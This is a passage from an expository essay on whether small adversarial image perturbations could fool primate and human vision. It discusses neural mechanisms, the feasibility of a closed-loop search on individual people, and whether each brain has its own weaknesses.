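Later stages may also ignore some of the activity they receive. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex correspond to the same perception. Recent work on binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different picture and the person sees only one at a time, makes this plausible. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) reports that neurons in the inferior temporal and prefrontal cortex switch between representing the seen and the unseen picture about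 every 60 milliseconds, so they can represent a picture that the viewer isn't aware of. But rivalry involves two complete pictures, and the brain may treat a faint perturbation differently.

*How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* reports another experiment, in which light directly activated neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. The monkeys were worst at detecting the activation when the screen was blank. The researchers considered two explanations. Connections within the area may damp the extra activity, or the activity may be too weak to cross a threshold in later areas. Either mechanism could also hide the effect of an image perturbation. But this support is limited, because a perturbed photograph is itself a picture on the screen, and the monkeys detected the activation better when a picture was shown.

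Random variation in neural responses is another possible explanation. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied networks with noise added to their early stages, similar to the variation in real neurons. The noise made the range of responses to a perturbed picture overlap with the range for the original, so later stages couldn't reliably tell the two apart. A moderate amount of noise gave the best protection, while too much harmed recognition of ordinary inputs. Noise could well hide the effect of a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1, which Guo and colleagues measured by averaging over many pictures. It is a less convincing explanation at a norm of 10, where neurons fire more than they do for preferred pictures.

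### What a closed-loop search on a person would need

To find out how small a budget can fool people, researchers would have to attack, measure people's answers, refit the model and attack again. Guo and colleagues did this with neurons and propose doing it with people. The main obstacle is that each answer provides so little information. A recording session yields a spike count from every site for every picture, five times a second, while a two-way choice yields at most one bit every second or two.

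If a perturbation makes a person choose the target on 52% of trials, it takes about 2,500 answers to put that result two standard errors above chance, or about 83 minutes at two seconds per answer. Testing each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph this way would take 24 years nonstop, even if changing each one alone had an effect that large. A search therefore has to start from a good model that narrows the possibilities. If a robust network could reduce them to 20 candidate perturbations, the same test would take about 28 hours.

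More efficient searches are possible. *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"* (John, 2026) describes a real-time loop in which neurons' responses guide an image generator. A generator has far fewer adjustable numbers than a picture has pixels. That would also help a search based on people's answers, but the search would miss any perturbation the generator can't produce. Researchers could also start with a model fitted to a person's brain scans and use the person's answers only to refine it.

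The same person would have to return for many sessions. The final test would need new pictures and mirrored or flipped controls, so that the effects of practice or a general preference couldn't be mistaken for success. The perturbation budget would also have to stay small. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that above an L2 norm of about 20, an attacker can change people's answers just by pasting in another object. *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), which used a model of monkey face neurons to guide an attack, therefore provides little evidence about small budgets. Its perturbations had L2 norms of 21.4 to 43, and Guo and colleagues describe them all as clearly visible.

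### Could each brain have its own weaknesses?

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in a 2015 review that each brain may have hidden weaknesses of its own. If so, existing experiments, which average many people's answers to the same perturbations, would mostly miss them. A pattern that strongly affected one person in a hundred would barely change the average, and only a search fitted to that person could find it.

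Individual networks have weaknesses of their own, since perturbations designed on one robust network lose some of their effect even on an independently trained copy. Brains differ in experience as well as wiring, so their weaknesses might differ more. Gaziv and colleagues list peculiarities of individual animals as one possible reason their model overestimated its control, but they couldn't separate these from flaws in the model or in its fit to the recorded neurons.

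*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found high trial-by-trial consistency between brain recordings from two monkeys that viewed the same 3,200 pictures of animals, cars, faces and other ordinary objects on natural backgrounds. This doesn't establish that the two brains would respond alike to a designed perturbation. The example of the coarse and fine patterns shows that two systems can agree almost perfectly on ordinary pictures and still respond differently to such a perturbation.

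Kriegeskorte's suggestion is therefore plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by fitting one attack to person A and another to person B, then showing both people both sets of perturbations. If each person's answers shift more under the attack fitted to them, the difference would measure how much of their vulnerability is specific to them.
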